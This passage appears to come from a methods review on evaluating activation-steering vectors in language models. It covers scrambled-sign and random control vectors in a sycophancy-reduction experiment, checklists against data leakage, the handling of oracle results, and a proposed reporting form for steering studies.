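The scrambled-answer test also produces control vectors. If researchers build a steering vector from contrastive pairs, they can build a control by swapping the correct and incorrect letters in some pairs, which reverses the sign of those pairs' activation differences. They can then score both vectors against the real answers to see whether the original does better. This comparison tests whether the correct labels matter, but it doesn't test whether they leaked.

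In *SteerCheck*, Luo and colleagues measured how such controls compare with random ones. They built a vector to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen3-14B, tested it on 128 questions, and compared it with 960 control vectors of three kinds. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, so the researchers scaled each one to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.09 to 0.11.

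The real vector raised the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23 on the logit scale.

| Control vectors (320 of each kind) | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | Cosine of 0.5 or more | Effect that 5% of them exceed | Number that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main activation directions | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 |
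| Real pair differences with random signs | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 |

The random directions were nearly perpendicular to the real vector, but a quarter of the sign-scrambled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with it. The four sign-scrambled vectors that outperformed the real vector all had cosines above 0.80. Because of these four, the p-value was (4 + 1)/(320 + 1) = 0.016, which missed the threshold of p < 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance.

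To see why scrambling leaves so much of the real vector, suppose each pair difference is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part of equal length, perpendicular to c. Averaging many differences keeps c, while the individual parts mostly cancel. With random signs, both parts mostly cancel, each shrinking in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs. Rescaling the scrambled vector to match the real one's strength enlarges both remainders equally, so the shared part still makes up much of the vector, however many pairs there are. In this example, the cosine between the scrambled and real vectors is typically about 0.6 in size, and is as likely to be negative as positive.

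Luo and colleagues predict the spread of these cosines with

A = rms(dᵢ · u)/rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the direction of the real vector with length 1, and rms is the root mean square over all pairs. In the main experiment A was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, the measured spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. One likely contributor in the main experiment is the answer format. Every preferred answer began with "No" and every other answer with "Yes", so the difference between these words was part of every pair.

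The same mechanism may explain why the shuffled vector in the Yuan and Vlachos audit turned every answer into "contradiction". A scrambled control can therefore be hard to outperform even if the real vector works. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, reversing the real vector changed the preference by −3.90, so its direction mattered.

Random directions have the opposite weakness, because they are easy to beat. When Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 controls by their cosine with the real vector, those at about 0.3 had 73% of the real vector's effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85%. A vector that beats random directions is better than a nearly unrelated one, but it may not have isolated the intended concept.

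Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the distribution of the cosines for any scrambled control. Both can be computed from the saved activations alone, and their scripts reproduce the alignment analysis in under a minute without a graphics processor. Testing enough controls takes more computation. With 100 control vectors of each of three kinds, their corrected p-value could not fall below 3/101, or about 0.03, however well the real vector performed.

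Exactly balancing the signs might reduce the problem. In the simple example, equal numbers of plus and minus signs would cancel c completely. In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues gave half of every 16 pairs a plus sign and the other half a minus sign. A vector for switching from English to French beat these controls in both models tested. They did not report how closely the balanced controls aligned with the real vectors, and they analyzed cosines after the main experiment, so both points need further testing.

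### Existing checklists and the evidence for them

Several reporting tools from other fields cover leakage. Researchers who fill in Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheets answer 21 questions, in which they must argue that the training and test data are separate, that every input is legitimate and that the test set fits the claim. *REFORMS* covers a whole study in eight modules, one of them on leakage. Its authors agreed on the items by discussion.

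For clinical prediction studies, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items to report. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for assessing such studies, 16 on developing a model and 18 on evaluating it. The analysis section of PROBAST+AI covers the risk of leakage, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used the tool.

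| Instrument | Intended users | Use for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Model info sheets | Researchers who base scientific claims on predictions | Data splits and legitimate inputs; no questions specific to steering |
| *REFORMS* | The same | Leakage within a wider account of the study |
| TRIPOD+AI | Authors of clinical prediction studies | A model for complete reporting |
| PROBAST+AI | Reviewers of clinical prediction studies | A model for judging the risk of bias |
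| Yuan and Vlachos's checklist | Steering researchers | Label bias, side effects and a logit-bias baseline; no item on data splits |
| SteerCheck | Steering researchers | Fixed settings, matched strengths and control vectors |

The two steering proposals complement the general checklists. Yuan and Vlachos's five items include reporting results with and without oracle gating, plotting how often the model gives each answer, and measuring the angle between the vector and the output words. A study could complete all five even if it built its vector from the test questions.

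There is little direct evidence that checklists catch leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan applied their info sheets to the four civil-war papers with leaks and concluded that the sheets would have exposed the leaks in all four. In the preprint, they add that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. But they already knew where the errors were when they tested the sheets, and they had designed the sheets themselves. A stronger test would give the sheets to reviewers who did not know which papers contained leaks.

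The sheets also depend on honest and accurate answers. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* notes that outsiders may not be able to verify these answers when researchers cannot share the data, as often happens in brain imaging. This should be less of a problem in steering, where many models and benchmarks are public.

A checklist also helps reviewers little if the original studies omit the relevant details. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used an older version of PROBAST, partly because many studies did not report their safeguards against leakage. The newer version was expected to reveal mostly missing information rather than demonstrated bias. Reviewers would have the same difficulty applying a steering checklist to older papers.

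### Oracle results and the cost of an audit

Oracle results are still useful for deciding whether to train a classifier to find the questions that the model gets wrong. If steering only those questions raises accuracy from 60% to 62%, there is little point in training one. An increase to 75% would make the classifier worth trying.

But part of such an increase comes from the answer key. The random vector from the earlier example, which flips 20% of the answers on two-choice questions, would raise accuracy here from 60% to 68%. The real vector's 15-point increase is therefore only seven points larger than the random vector's. Oracle results should appear separately from usable ones, next to the oracle result for a random vector.

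A full audit takes too long for some methods. Korkmaz estimates that retraining a model for each of 200 shuffles would have raised the running time of one simulation study from 75 minutes to over 100 hours. Mean-difference vectors are much faster to rebuild, because the saved activations stay the same and only the signs change. Most of the time goes to scoring the steered model again.

The size of the claim can determine how much checking is worthwhile. One scrambled run on 200 questions can rule out a leak large enough to explain a 20-point gain, except for kinds of leak that scrambling cannot reveal. For a two-point gain, this would take at least 20 runs. The label record, the duplicate search, separate grading and the logit bias take little enough effort to include in every study. Human ratings and hundreds of control vectors make sense when a paper claims that a vector represents a particular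 concept.

### A reporting form

The last column of this form separates checks that researchers have already tried from new proposals that still need testing.

| Item | What to report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the method should do, and what information its users will have | Info sheets include this; their designers tried them on four papers |
| Label record | Every step that read labels, with the questions and the purpose | New proposal; logs and code helped auditors in one study |
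| Split | Unit of the split, search for duplicates, number found and what happened to them | Tested; has exposed duplicates in real data |
| Settings | Number tried, questions used to choose them, and when the choice became final | In use in steering studies |
| Scrambled answers | Average score, number of runs, majority-class rate and margin of chance | Recommended in a similar form for ordinary prediction; new proposal for steering |
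| Scoring | Whether the model wrote freely, when the answer file was opened, and how well any judge agrees with people | Free writing tested in model editing; separate grading program is a new proposal |
| Renamed options | Results for each assignment of letters | Tested on four models |
| Tasks already done well | Accuracy before and after steering, and which wrong answers appeared | Tested, with the full audit on one small model |
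| Baselines | Unsteered model, prompting with the same labels, and a logit bias | Tested |
| Control vectors | How many, how built, how strong, their cosines with the real vector, and A | Tested in detail on one model and behaviour |
| Oracle results | A separate column, with the oracle result for a random vector | Separate reporting in use; random comparison is a new proposal |
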